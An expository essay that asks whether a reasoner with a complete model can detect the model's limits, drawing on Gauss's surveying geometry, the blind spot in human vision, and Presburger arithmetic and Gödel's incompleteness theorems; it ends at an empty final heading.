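# Can a reasoner with a complete model of its domain detect that the model has boundaries?

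## What a complete model is and what its boundary would be

A model is the set of variables, possibilities and rules with which a reasoner represents some part of the world, called the model's domain. A street map is a model of a town, and a bookmaker's list of odds is a model of a race. All models leave things out, and people mostly know roughly what theirs leave out. For example, nobody expects a street map to show which shops are open. But sometimes a reasoner has no idea that anything is missing. Whether such a reasoner could find out is an old question in the theory of knowledge. It is also a practical question in fields such as astronomy, medicine and statistics, where an unsuspected factor can distort results for years.

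The question is sharpest for a complete model, meaning one that yields an answer to every question anyone can put in its terms. Completeness of this kind is easy to come by and guarantees little. Take a model of the weather with one variable, rain or no rain, and one rule, that it always rains. It yields an answer for every hour of every day. It is also false, and it leaves out the wind. (Logicians use "complete" for a more exact property of formal theories, that they prove or refute every sentence in their language.)

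A model's boundary separates what it can represent from what it cannot. Wind lies outside the boundary of the rain model. Since wind affects the weather, it is a missing variable, which is a factor that affects the domain but that the model cannot represent.

Internal consistency is the absence of contradiction among a reasoner's own beliefs, or between those beliefs and the data the reasoner has attended to. Agreement with attended data is a weak requirement, because someone who believes it is always raining can meet it by never going near a window. Looking out of the window would be an outside check, which is a test using an instrument, intervention, vocabulary or observer that does not come from the model. If the afternoon were dry, the check would produce a residual, the difference between what a model predicts and what someone observes. A residual is one kind of trace, which is a pattern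 among the things a model does represent that would not be there if nothing were missing.

### Lacking the answer and lacking the question

Nobody knows what Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on the day of his murder. This is ordinary ignorance, since anyone can ask the question but the evidence is gone. Caesar also could not have known that his sword contained tungsten. Rescher (2009) gives both examples in *The Reach of Ignorance* and attributes the second to missing concepts rather than missing brain power. Romans had no concept of tungsten, so they could not wonder about it. A Roman inventory of the sword's materials could have had an entry for every material Romans recognised and still have omitted tungsten.

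In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give an example of the same condition, which they call limited awareness. A conservationist wants to rid the land of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or carry on uprooting it by hand. She considers two possible states, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two options and two states make four combinations, from which she can build 16 distinct propositions with "and", "or" and "not". Once she assigns probabilities to the four combinations, the rules of probability fix the probabilities of all 16 propositions, so her model is complete.

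Her model leaves out the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. Her probabilities don't reveal the omission, because they already add up to one, as they should. A good result would not have revealed it either. In the Australian release of the 1920s on which Steele and Stefánsson based the story, the moth did wipe out the cactus, though other imported pest controls in the country ended badly. They also note that internal consistency is a weak requirement in general, since a person who is almost certain that the moon is made of green cheese can obey the probability calculus throughout.

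They use "awareness" broadly. A person can be unaware of a familiar possibility that has momentarily slipped their mind, or of one for which nobody yet has the concepts. Both kinds of unawareness can have the same effect during a decision, but a reminder is enough to fix the first and would not have helped Caesar. Economists and logicians have built formal models of unawareness.

### Three questions and an argument

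Any reasoner with a complete model faces three questions.

- Detection: can the reasoner tell that something is missing?
- Identification: can the reasoner tell what is missing?
- Confirmation: can the reasoner establish that nothing is missing?

A reasoner may know that there are truths it does not know, yet be unable to identify any of them as true. Rescher compares knowing that someone is in the Library of Congress with knowing who is there. In logical notation, with K for "I know that", the difference lies in the order of the symbols. The formula K(∃p)(p and not Kp) means that I know there is some truth I do not know, which is a sensible and surely correct belief. The formula (∃p)K(p and not Kp) means that there is a particular truth that I know to be true and also know that I do not know. That is a contradiction, because if I know it to be true, then I know it.

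There is a simple argument that a reasoner with a complete model cannot get even as far as detection.

1. A complete model yields an answer to every question that the reasoner can pose in its terms.
2. From inside the model, the reasoner could notice a lack only by meeting a question with no answer or a contradiction.
3. Because the model is complete, the reasoner meets no question with no answer.
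4. Because the reasoner is internally consistent, the reasoner meets no contradiction, either among the model's answers or between those answers and the data attended to so far.
5. So nothing inside the model signals a lack, whether or not something is missing.

The steps follow, and the conclusion holds for a reasoner who consults only the model. The weak point is the phrase "so far" in step 4. A model that answers every question makes many predictions, any of which could be wrong. If the missing factor affects something the model does represent, a new measurement made entirely in the model's own terms can disagree with the prediction and end the consistency that had held so far.

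For this to happen, the factor must leave a trace larger than the errors of the instruments. The reasoner must also be willing to treat the trace as a fault in the model, even though it could nearly always be explained as instrument error. If a missing factor leaves no trace, the argument holds, and more data of the same kind will not help.

### Surveyors on a sphere and on a cylinder

All of this can be worked out exactly in a geometric example. Some surveyors live on a surface and can measure lengths and angles along it, but cannot leave it or see it from outside. Their model is plane geometry, and by a straight line they mean the shortest path between two points. The model gives an answer to any question about a figure made of such lines, and one of its theorems is that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

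Suppose that the surface is in fact a sphere. A triangle with one corner at the north pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, so its angles add up to 270 degrees. Smaller triangles exceed 180 degrees by less. The rule for a sphere of radius R is

excess = area / R²,

with the excess in radians (one radian is about 206,265 arcseconds, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). On the Earth, with a radius of 6,371 km, a triangle whose sides are all 100 km long has an area of about 4,330 km². Its excess is therefore about 0.000107 radians, or 22 arcseconds. That is the angle that one centimetre covers at a distance of about 94 metres. A good instrument can pick it up. For a triangle with 10 km sides the excess is only 0.22 arcseconds, and surveyors who never worked on a larger scale might never notice it.

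These magnitudes are realistic for a land survey. In *General Investigations of Curved Surfaces* (1827; English translation 1902), Gauss gave an excess of almost 15 arcseconds for the largest triangle in his survey, whose longest side was about 110 km.

A residual of 22 arcseconds could have more than one cause. The surveyors would probably suspect a faulty instrument first, and they can test that. An instrument that reads every angle slightly too large adds the same error to every triangle, whereas the excess on a sphere grows with the triangle's area, so doubling the sides would raise it from 22 arcseconds to 88. Such a pattern is a trace of the curvature, and the surveyors can use it to measure the curvature as well as detect it. Dividing the excess by the area gives 1/R², so they can calculate the sphere's radius from one good triangle, even though they can never visit its centre.

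However, they have identified curvature, not a third dimension. The reason is a theorem that Gauss presented to the Royal Society of Göttingen in October 1827. ThatsMaths' *Gaussian Curvature* (2018) traces the work to his experience of surveying and map-making, and says he called the result the Theorema Egregium, or "outstanding theorem". The curvature at any point of a surface is 1/(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the bends in the directions where the surface bends most and least sharply. On a sphere both radii are R, so the curvature is 1/R².

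Gauss proved that anyone who can compute the length of every short step on the surface can compute its curvature from those lengths alone, even though this definition of curvature seems to depend on how the surface sits in the space around it. Bending the surface without stretching it therefore leaves the curvature at every point unchanged. Gauss also showed that the excess of a triangle equals the total curvature inside it, which explains the rule for the sphere.

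The theorem also limits what the surveyors can learn. Suppose their surface is a cylinder. Around the cylinder the radius is r, but along its length the surface is straight, so the second radius is infinite and the curvature is zero. The angles of any triangle that does not wrap around the cylinder add up to exactly 180 degrees, so even better instruments would find no excess. Gauss therefore treated the plane and the cylinder as "essentially identical" for measurements within the surface. His student Bernhard Riemann took the same view in his 1854 lecture *On the Hypotheses which lie at the Bases of Geometry*. He said that a plane can be made into a cylinder by bending alone, so all the theorems of plane geometry stay valid on it, whereas flattening a sphere requires stretching it.

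The surveyors on the cylinder have one way to detect that their plane model has a boundary. If the cylinder is 40 km around, one of them can plant a flag, walk 40 km straight around the cylinder, and reach the flag from the other side. In plane geometry, a straight line never returns to its starting point. But the plane model gives them no reason to make this trip, and surveyors who stayed within a patch 30 km across could measure triangles forever without finding a discrepancy.

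Even coming back to the flag does not strictly force them to give up the flat model. They could maintain that the land is flat and repeats every 40 km, with an identical flag and survey party in each copy. That account fits every observation made on the surface. Most people would rightly find it extravagant, but their objection would rest on a preference for simpler explanations and not on any contradiction.

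Neither test can confirm that the world is a plane. Suppose the surveyors measure a triangle with 100 km sides and find that its angles sum to 180 degrees, to within one arcsecond. They can conclude that they are not on a sphere the size of the Earth, but a sphere with a radius of more than about 30,000 km would have an excess of less than one arcsecond and pass the same test. Likewise, a straight walk of 1,000 km with no sign of the flag rules out a return within that distance in that direction, but a larger cylinder remains possible. More surveying could rule out larger spheres and cylinders, but never all of them.

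### Kant, Wittgenstein and Rescher on limits

Immanuel Kant used a surveyor's image for the same problem nearly half a century before Gauss's theorem. He wrote in the *Doctrine of Method* of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that if the earth looks flat to me, I see more land ahead wherever I go, and I learn only how far my present knowledge extends. Once I know that the earth is a sphere, I can measure one degree of its surface and work out the size of the whole, including the parts I have never seen. Kant thought that human reason was like the sphere and that a critical philosophy could calculate its extent. He complained that David Hume had placed certain questions beyond the horizon of reason without determining where that horizon lay. But Kant's image assumes that the earth's curvature is the same everywhere, which surveyors would have to establish, because one triangle gives only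 the curvature of the patch it covers.

Two years later, in section 57 of the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), Kant distinguished boundaries ("bounds" in older translations) from limits. A boundary presupposes a space beyond it, as the surface of a box presupposes space around the box. A limit is a mere negation, meaning that a quantity is incomplete, and it implies nothing about what lies beyond. In his view, mathematics and natural science have limits but no boundaries. They can keep making discoveries forever without reaching an edge, even though some matters lie wholly outside their sphere.

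Kant believed that metaphysics brings reason to a boundary. His evidence was that experience never fully satisfies reason, because every answer it gives raises a further question, and he took this dissatisfaction as a sign of something beyond the boundary. A reasoner with a complete model would not have this evidence, because its questions would come to an end.

In the preface to his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that to draw a limit to thinking, we would have to think both sides of the limit, and so think what cannot be thought. He concluded that we can draw the limit only in language, and that whatever lies on the other side is nonsense. This is a serious difficulty for a reasoner who hopes to map a model's boundary from within, but less so for one who only wants to know whether there is a boundary. Surveyors who find that a triangle's angles add up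 to 22 arcseconds more than 180 degrees can tell that plane geometry gives the wrong answer before they have thought of curvature. They need that concept to describe what plane geometry leaves out, and once they have it, they are working with a larger model, which has a boundary of its own.

Rescher, alluding to Hegel, similarly concludes that we cannot draw the line between what lies inside our knowledge and what lies outside it, because we have no access to the outside. In particular, we can confirm that we know enough to answer our current questions, but never that this knowledge will be enough for the questions that later grow out of them. Applied to models, this means a reasoner may be able to verify that a model is complete, but that doesn't help it verify that the model is exhaustive.

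Rescher rejects Kant's comparison of knowledge to geography. Explorers who know that the earth is a sphere can calculate how much of it they have yet to see, but nobody knows how much there is to know in total, so nobody can work out what fraction is missing. Rescher makes an exception for small, closed domains, but not for natural science. A person could know everything in the 1995 Boston telephone directory, because its pages contain all there is to know in that domain.

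## The blind spot in human vision

Each human eye has a small region in which it sees nothing. Anyone can find it in about a minute, but the earliest known report of it dates from the 1660s.

The retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, contains the receptor cells that respond to light. Nerve fibres from all over the retina leave the eye at one place, as the optic nerve. That place has no receptors, so light that falls there produces no signal. *Asymmetrical color filling-in from the nasal to the temporal side* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of the resulting blind spot as about 6 degrees by 8. Its centre is about 15 degrees from the point at which the eye is looking, on the side nearer the ear. At a distance of 60 cm, the blind spot covers an area about the size of a playing card.

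A person's view is like a complete model because it has some colour or pattern in every direction, even where the eye has no information. People don't notice the gap partly because they have two eyes. Each eye's blind spot is towards its own side, where the other eye can see. Another reason is that the eyes make a small jump every 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to Churchland and Ramachandran's *Filling in*, so an object that falls in the gap at one moment is usually out of it at the next.

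Even a person who closes one eye and stares does not see a hole, because the gap takes on the look of its surroundings. Li and colleagues studied this by showing 12 people coloured rings that fitted around the edge of the blind spot. With a single-colour ring, everyone saw the colour spread into the middle. When the half nearer the nose and the half nearer the ear differed in colour, the colour on the nose side typically filled about 75 percent of the gap. When one colour was above the other, the two usually met halfway.

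### Mariotte's experiment

An account by Edme Mariotte, a physicist at the Paris Academy of Sciences, reached English readers in Justel's *A New Discovery Touching Vision* (1668), a summary in the *Philosophical Transactions* of printed letters that Justel had sent from Paris. Mariotte had often noticed, when dissecting human and animal eyes, that the optic nerve enters the back of the eye off-centre. In humans it enters a little above the centre and nearer the nose, while the image of whatever we look at directly falls at the centre. He wanted to know what happened to light that landed on the nerve. Since the image in the eye is upside down and reversed, an object has to be slightly below and to the ear side of where we are looking for its image to land there.

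He fixed a small round paper to a dark wall at eye height, and a second one about two feet to the right and a little lower. He closed his left eye, kept his right eye on the first paper, and backed away. At about ten feet, the second paper vanished. He could still see objects beyond it, so it had not simply gone too far to the side to be visible. The slightest movement of his eye brought it back. He repeated the test at other distances, changing the gap between the papers in proportion, and then with the left eye and the second paper on the left.

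Readers can do the same with a sheet of paper by drawing a small cross and, 7 cm to its right, a dot about 1 cm wide. If they close the left eye, look steadily at the cross with the right, and bring the sheet slowly closer from about 40 cm, the dot should disappear at around 25 cm. If it doesn't, the eye has probably drifted towards it. Ramachandran and Hirstein, in *Three Laws of Qualia* (1997), suggest aiming the blind spot at the middle of an outstretched finger, which still looks whole.

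The anatomist Jean Pecquet replied to Mariotte that everyone wondered why "no person before you hath been aware of this Privation of Sight". The test needs only two marks and one working eye, so people could have done it thousands of years earlier, but they had no reason to stare at one mark while attending to another at exactly the right angle. Mariotte got his reason from dissection, which was an outside check on vision. He was like surveyors on a cylinder who have a reason to suspect that walking straight will bring them back to their flag.

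Mariotte and Pecquet disagreed about the cause of the blind spot. Mariotte noticed that the retina seemed to cover the nerve, while the choroid, a membrane behind the retina, stopped at its edge. He concluded that the choroid must be the organ of sight. Pecquet defended the retina and blamed the trunks of its blood vessels, which enter the eye with the nerve and might block the light, much as a patch of missing tin leaves a hole in a mirror's image. Pecquet was right about the retina, but his explanation of the blind spot was wrong. Neither man knew about receptor cells. The encyclopedia entry *Mariotte, Edme* records that the quarrel continued until Mariotte's death in 1684, although no one disputed the discovery itself.

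Finding one gap also did not show that there were no others. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2026) lists the shadows of retinal blood vessels among the places where the eye loses information, though Pecquet had thought the vessels' smaller branches too fine to affect the image. The paper also lists the centre of the retina, which has no rods, the receptors that work in dim light. In near darkness, people therefore have another blind area exactly where they are looking.

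### Preferring what the eye cannot see

People who can't see the gap might still trust what they see there less. Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) tested this in five experiments in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*. Subjects looked at a cross while two striped discs appeared, one on each side. Some discs had a small central patch whose stripes ran at right angles to the rest, and subjects had to pick the disc without a patch. Shutter glasses let the experimenters show each disc to only one eye. A disc on the left fell on the left eye's blind spot, but the right eye could see all of it. The patch was 2.4 degrees across and the blind spots averaged just under 5 degrees, so a patch in the blind spot disappeared and the disc looked continuous.

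Of the 175 participants, 56 failed a screening test and 19 more were excluded from the analysis for other reasons, leaving 100. When a patch was visible, subjects in the first experiment chose correctly 98.8 percent of the time. In the important trials, both discs looked continuous but one was in a blind spot. If subjects could tell which one, they should have picked the other disc, because it certainly had no patch, while the one in the blind spot might have had a patch they couldn't see. Otherwise, they should have picked each disc about equally often.

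Instead, subjects preferred the disc in the blind spot. The table shows by how many percentage points a disc's chance of being chosen changed when it appeared on the ear side of one eye's view rather than the nose side of the other's.

| Experiment | Subjects | Task | At the blind spot | At comparison locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Pick the continuous disc | +15.0 | None tested |
| 2 | 27 | Pick the continuous disc | +12.5 | +6.6 (above) |
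| 3 | 24 | Pick the continuous disc | +13.2 | +2.9 (nearer the centre), +4.8 (further out) |
| 4 | 25 | Pick the disc with a patch | −7.7 | None tested |
| 5 | 24 (all from experiment 4) | Pick the continuous disc | +14.5 | +5.8 (above) |

Part of the effect is unrelated to the blind spot, since people slightly favoured discs on the ear side even where they could see them in full. Combining the four experiments with the same task, Ehinger and colleagues put the preference at the blind spot at 13.8 points, which is 9.4 more than elsewhere on that side. In the fourth experiment, subjects had to find the patch. They should have favoured the blind spot, the only place that could hide one, but they favoured the other disc, so they did not just like choosing the blind spot's location. The fifth experiment tested whether they had merely learned that patches never appear in the blind spot. This time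 the experimenters never showed a patch at the comparison location on the ear side either, and the preference there remained much weaker than at the blind spot.

To prefer one disc, a subject's visual system must somehow distinguish it from the other. The subjects' choices therefore contained a trace of the blind spot, which the experimenters found by comparing hundreds of trials per person. The subjects did not use this trace to correct for the gap. Ehinger and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the preference. The visual system may predict the missing stripes from their surroundings and compare the prediction with incoming signals. Elsewhere those signals are noisy and differ slightly from the prediction, but the blind spot sends no signals that could differ from it.

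Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, asked subjects directly about their confidence instead of inferring it from a choice between discs. They used the blind area that appears at the centre of gaze in the dark. Their 18 subjects judged whether discs were continuous, then reported which of two judgments they trusted more. In near darkness, subjects were right 54 percent of the time about discs at the centre of gaze, little better than guessing, and 90 percent of the time about discs 8 degrees to the side. Yet when both discs were continuous, they trusted their judgment of the central one about two times in three. When the disc at the side had a visible patch, they showed no clear preference. The preference for the central disc may partly be a habit from daylight, when central vision is sharpest.

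People become less confident when they can see that something is missing. Baykan and colleagues showed people lines that were whole, had the middle cut out, or had the middle hidden behind a disc. In one experiment, 55 people judged whether the middle of each line ran in the same direction as the rest. They could only guess when the middle was absent or hidden, and in over 90 percent of comparisons they trusted their judgment of a whole line more than their judgment of an incomplete one. Low confidence can therefore alert people to a gap in what they are looking at, but it is much less likely to alert them to a gap in their own eyesight. This makes feeling sure poor evidence that their information is complete.

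### The dispute over filling in

In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) argued against the common claim among psychologists that the brain "fills in" the blind spot. He imagined walking into a room whose wallpaper has hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. You see at once that they are all Marilyns, although only the centre of your vision is sharp enough to recognise a face and you have looked directly at only a few. He thought it virtually certain that your brain holds no detailed copies of the others. It only represents that the rest are the same, much as a paint-by-numbers picture can mark a region as blue without any blue paint.

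Dennett explained the blind spot in the same way. The brain labels the surface around the gap, for example as "plaid", and the label covers the gap too. The brain has never received signals from that part of the retina, so it has no mechanism that treats their absence as a fault. On this view, the brain fails to represent the gap as empty, without representing it as full.

Ramachandran and Hirstein answered with demonstrations. If a yellow ring surrounds the blind spot and its hole is slightly smaller than the blind spot, people see a solid yellow disc. If there are several rings and only one surrounds the blind spot, that one stands out immediately. They asked, "How can something you are ignoring pop out at you?" They also compared the finger that looks whole across the blind spot with a finger partly hidden behind another. You can imagine the hidden finger cut in two, but you can't decide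 to see the middle of the yellow disc as pink.

These demonstrations are less decisive than they look, because a region labelled "yellow" might stand out among rings just as well as one with the colour drawn in. Both sides also reject the idea of a picture on an inner screen, and Ramachandran and Hirstein use "filling in" to mean only that people see colours and patterns where there is no input. The two sides disagree about whether the brain does anything specific for the missing region.

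Evidence is mixed on whether completion across the blind spot happens in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. This area contains a map of the visual field, with a patch for each blind spot. In *Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1*, Azzi, Gattass and colleagues (2015) found that a long moving bar could activate neurons in that patch in capuchin monkeys. But in *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot*, Urale, Puckett and colleagues (2022) scanned nine people as bars crossed the blind spot and found no response in the patch, even though nobody reported seeing a bar split in two. They concluded that completion probably happens at later stages. However, brain scans pool the activity of many neurons and could miss a weak response.

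Experiments on what people see favour an active process. Li and colleagues' subjects mostly agreed on where two colours met inside the gap, which a label meaning "same as the surroundings" would not determine. The uneven split between the colours also fits the idea that colour spreads across the brain's map, which gives more space to regions nearer the centre of gaze.

Further evidence comes from an artificial blind spot. In Ramachandran and Gregory's *Perceptual Filling In of Artificially Induced Scotomas in Human Vision* (1991), subjects stared at a point 6 degrees away from a small grey square on a twinkling background. After a while, the square vanished into the twinkle. According to Scientific American, a person who then looks at a blank grey wall sees a twinkling patch where the square had been. This would be hard to explain if the brain had simply ignored the square.

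Filling-in may not work the same way at artificial gaps as it does at the blind spot. Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, had 59 people judge the number of stripes in moving bars, and found stronger filling-in at the blind spot than at artificial gaps of the same size and position. Overall, the evidence supports Ramachandran's view that the visual system produces something specific for the missing region, though it is unclear where in the brain this happens. Dennett's explanation of why people don't notice the gap could still be right, because a brain can complete a pattern without registering that part of it was missing.

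### Anton syndrome

Dennett compared the ordinary blind spot to a tiny case of anosognosia, which is unawareness of one's own disability. Anton syndrome is a far more serious case. Damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, often from a stroke, can blind a person whose eyes still work. Many people blinded this way know they are blind, but some insist that they can see. They may confidently misdescribe a visitor's clothes, walk into furniture, and blame poor lighting or the wrong glasses.

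Neurologists do not fully agree on the cause. One explanation is that the damage also affects the brain systems that normally register the loss of sight, or cuts them off from the visual cortex. Dennett made a similar point about anosognosia in general, saying that these patients have lost mechanisms they once had, whereas healthy people never had a mechanism that expects signals from the blind spot. Another possibility is that patients mistake mental images for sight. Ramachandran and Hirstein describe a woman, blind in one part of her visual field, who saw vivid cartoon-like drawings there 20 or 30 times a day. They suggest that images from memory look real when no signals from the eyes compete with them.

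Mariotte's colleagues accepted his result as soon as they tried it, because they could see the paper vanish and come back. People with Anton syndrome get much stronger evidence of their blindness every time they reach for a cup and miss. But they have to recognise that they missed because they couldn't see, and the brain damage may have impaired their ability to do so.

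## Arithmetic without multiplication, and arithmetic that describes its own proofs

An experiment can show that people fail to notice their blind spot, but not that noticing it would be impossible. Logicians can sometimes prove impossibility, because they can write down a reasoner's whole model as a list of axioms. One such model is Presburger arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

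Mojżesz Presburger, a student of the logician Alfred Tarski, presented the theory at a congress in Warsaw in September 1929. Its sentences use variables for numbers, the symbols 0, 1, + and =, and logical words such as "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". Presburger included negative numbers, but logicians now often use only 0, 1, 2 and so on. With only these numbers, the theory doesn't need a symbol for "less than", because "x is less than y" means that adding some number other than 0 to x gives y.

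The language can express more than one might expect. In *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, Haase gives the example of finding the largest amount that nobody can pay exactly with coins of given values. For coins worth 3 and 5, the answer is 7. Presburger arithmetic can express this because 3z is z + z + z.

The theory is consistent, because its axioms are all true of the whole numbers and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. Presburger proved that it is also complete in the logicians' sense. His proof contains a procedure that decides whether any sentence in the theory is true, by removing "for every" and "there is" one at a time. For example, it can decide the sentence "every x is either y + y for some y, or z + z + 1 for some z".

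1. "There is a y such that x = y + y" becomes "x leaves remainder 0 on division by 2".
2. "There is a z such that x = z + z + 1" becomes "x leaves remainder 1 on division by 2".
3. The sentence now reads "every x leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 2". Only the remainder matters, so it is enough to test x = 0 and x = 1.
4. Both pass, so the sentence is true.

Martin Davis programmed the procedure in 1954 for a computer with a memory of 1,024 words. Stansifer (1984), in *Presburger's Article on Integer Arithmetic*, thinks this was probably the first theorem-proving program. It would have been impractical for long sentences. As Haase recounts, Fischer and Rabin showed in 1974 that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with a sentence's length. In principle, though, a machine can answer every question in the language.

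### What addition cannot define

Presburger arithmetic can multiply a variable by any fixed number, but it cannot multiply two variables together. The proof of this limit uses eventually periodic sets. *Three views on Presburger arithmetic* (Chistikov, 2026) defines a set as eventually periodic if there are numbers N and k, with k > 0, such that for every x > N, x is in the set exactly when x + k is.

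1. Suppose a formula about x defines a set of numbers. Presburger's procedure turns it into a combination of two kinds of statement, which compare x with a fixed number or give its remainder on division by a fixed number.
2. A comparison such as "x is less than 50" stops changing once x is large enough. A statement about remainders repeats forever, with the divisor as its period.
3. Joining such statements with "and", "or" and "not" gives another eventually periodic set, whose period is a common multiple of the old ones. So every set that the language can define is eventually periodic.
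4. The set of squares is not. Suppose it repeated with period k beyond N, and choose m larger than both. Since m² is a square, m² + k would have to be one too. But the next square after m² is m² + 2m + 1, which is larger than m² + k.
5. If the language could define multiplication, it could define the squares as the numbers equal to y × y for some y. So it cannot define multiplication.

*Logic Exercise Sheet 12* (Nipkow, Krauss and Böhme, 2009) includes a version of this proof as an exercise for students in Munich. The Lean community's *Presburger definability and semilinear sets* contains a computer-checked version.

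A reasoner confined to Presburger arithmetic therefore lacks multiplication, but it has no unanswered questions and cannot state what is missing. Surveyors on a sphere could detect its curvature by measuring a larger triangle, but no calculation in the reasoner's language could contradict its theory, because every theorem about addition is true and introducing multiplication does not change the result of any sum.

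Only someone reading Presburger's axioms from outside the language can see a trace of multiplication in them. He needed to state that if several copies of a add up to the same number as equally many copies of b, then a = b. He explained that he had no multiplication symbol, so he used one axiom for two copies, another for three, and so on without end. A reader who sees the pattern will want a single axiom with a variable for the number of copies, but the language has no such sentence.

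According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry, in a suitable formal language, is also complete in this sense and has a decision procedure. So the surveyors' plane geometry is complete even though it is false on a sphere.

### Gödel's two theorems

Peano arithmetic has addition, multiplication and axioms of induction, which state that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Multiplication lets us code a sequence of numbers as one number. For example, 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the sequence 3, 1, 2. A formula is a sequence of symbols and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so both can have code numbers. "Number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can prove or refute for any particular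 x and y.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel published two theorems that he had proved with this method. They concern formal systems, meaning theories whose axioms and proofs a machine could check. The first theorem below includes an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. Its statement uses Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, and no induction.

- **First theorem.** If F is a consistent formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, then there is a sentence in F's language that F neither proves nor disproves.
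- **Second theorem.** If F is a consistent formal system that contains Peano arithmetic, then F does not prove Con(F), the sentence stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F.

The second theorem also holds for somewhat weaker systems. In both theorems, "contains" can mean that F has translated versions of the axioms, as set theory does.

For Peano arithmetic, the argument starts from a sentence G that Gödel showed how to construct. Peano arithmetic proves that G is true if and only if Peano arithmetic has no proof of G. If it proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking the code of that proof is a calculation in arithmetic. It would then prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

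Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside the theory. Peano arithmetic then proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Peano arithmetic can prove this last step too, so it proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

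A reasoner who uses only Peano arithmetic is thus better placed than one who uses only Presburger arithmetic. The first reasoner can prove that Peano arithmetic is either inconsistent or incomplete, and can write down a particular sentence that the theory does not prove if the theory is consistent. But the reasoner cannot drop the condition that the theory is consistent. To prove "Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic does not prove it", the reasoner would have to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which would make the second half false, much as in Rescher's contradiction.

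The result depends on how the consistency sentence defines a proof. Rosser used a different definition, under which a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. If a theory is consistent, the two definitions agree about which sentences it proves. Peano arithmetic can prove that it is consistent in Rosser's sense, but this gives little reassurance to someone who doubts its consistency, because they have no reason to think that the definitions agree.

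### A consistent theory with a false axiom

Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and consider the theory formed by adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new theory is false but consistent. If it led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic alone would refute the new axiom and thereby prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

A reasoner could hold this theory forever without meeting a contradiction. The theory implies that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The reasoner can test 0, 1, 600 or any other number, and the theory will prove that the number doesn't code such a proof. But it never proves that no number does, so the reasoner can always suppose that the code is larger, as the surveyors could always suppose a larger cylinder.

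The theory even proves its own inconsistency. It contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also be a contradiction in the theory. A person's beliefs can therefore be consistent even if they include the belief that they are inconsistent.

If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then adding the opposite axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, also gives a consistent theory. The two theories contradict each other. An inconsistent theory cannot be true, but both of these are consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

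### Numbers that no sentence excludes

Logicians use "model" in almost the opposite of its everyday sense. For them, a model of a theory is a collection of objects, with operations on them, in which all the theory's sentences are true. The intended model of Peano arithmetic is the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The false theory above must have a different model. Something in that model has to count as the code for a proof of 0 = 1, and no ordinary number does. The model must therefore contain "infinite" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones.

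These nonstandard numbers remain possible even if the reasoner's theory contains every truth of arithmetic, so dropping the false axiom and filling the gaps in Peano arithmetic would not rule them out.

1. Let T be the set of all true sentences about the whole numbers, in a language with addition and multiplication. T is complete, because for each sentence either it or its negation is true. By the first theorem, no program could list a set of axioms for T.
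2. Add a new name, c, and the endless list of sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on.
3. Any finite selection from T and this list is true of the ordinary numbers, if c names a large enough one. For example, if the selection stops at c > 1,000, c can be 1,001.
4. The compactness theorem of logic states that if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model.
5. So there is a model in which every truth of arithmetic holds and which contains an object c larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number.

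The compactness theorem follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, from his 1929 dissertation, which implies that every consistent set of sentences has a model. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so every inconsistent set has a finite part that is also inconsistent. The completeness theorem is about the rules of logic and does not conflict with the incompleteness of arithmetic.

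The extra object remains in the model when the name c is removed from the language. It behaves like a number in every way the language can describe. It is even or odd, has a successor, and is a product of primes. Any sentence true of the ordinary numbers is also true in this larger model, so no sentence can rule the larger model out. Even a reasoner who knew all the truths of arithmetic could not use them to confirm that the ordinary numbers are the only ones.

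Presburger arithmetic has unintended models too, and some are easy to describe. One consists of pairs (q, n), where q is zero or a positive fraction and n is a whole number, which may be negative unless q is zero. Pairs are added part by part, so (½, 3) + (½, 4) = (1, 7). The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on behave as the ordinary numbers, and (1, 0) is larger than all of them. *Multi-Dimensional Interpretations of Presburger Arithmetic in Itself* (2020) notes that Peano arithmetic has no unintended model this explicit, with rules a computer could follow for both addition and multiplication.

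### Outside checks and what they take on trust

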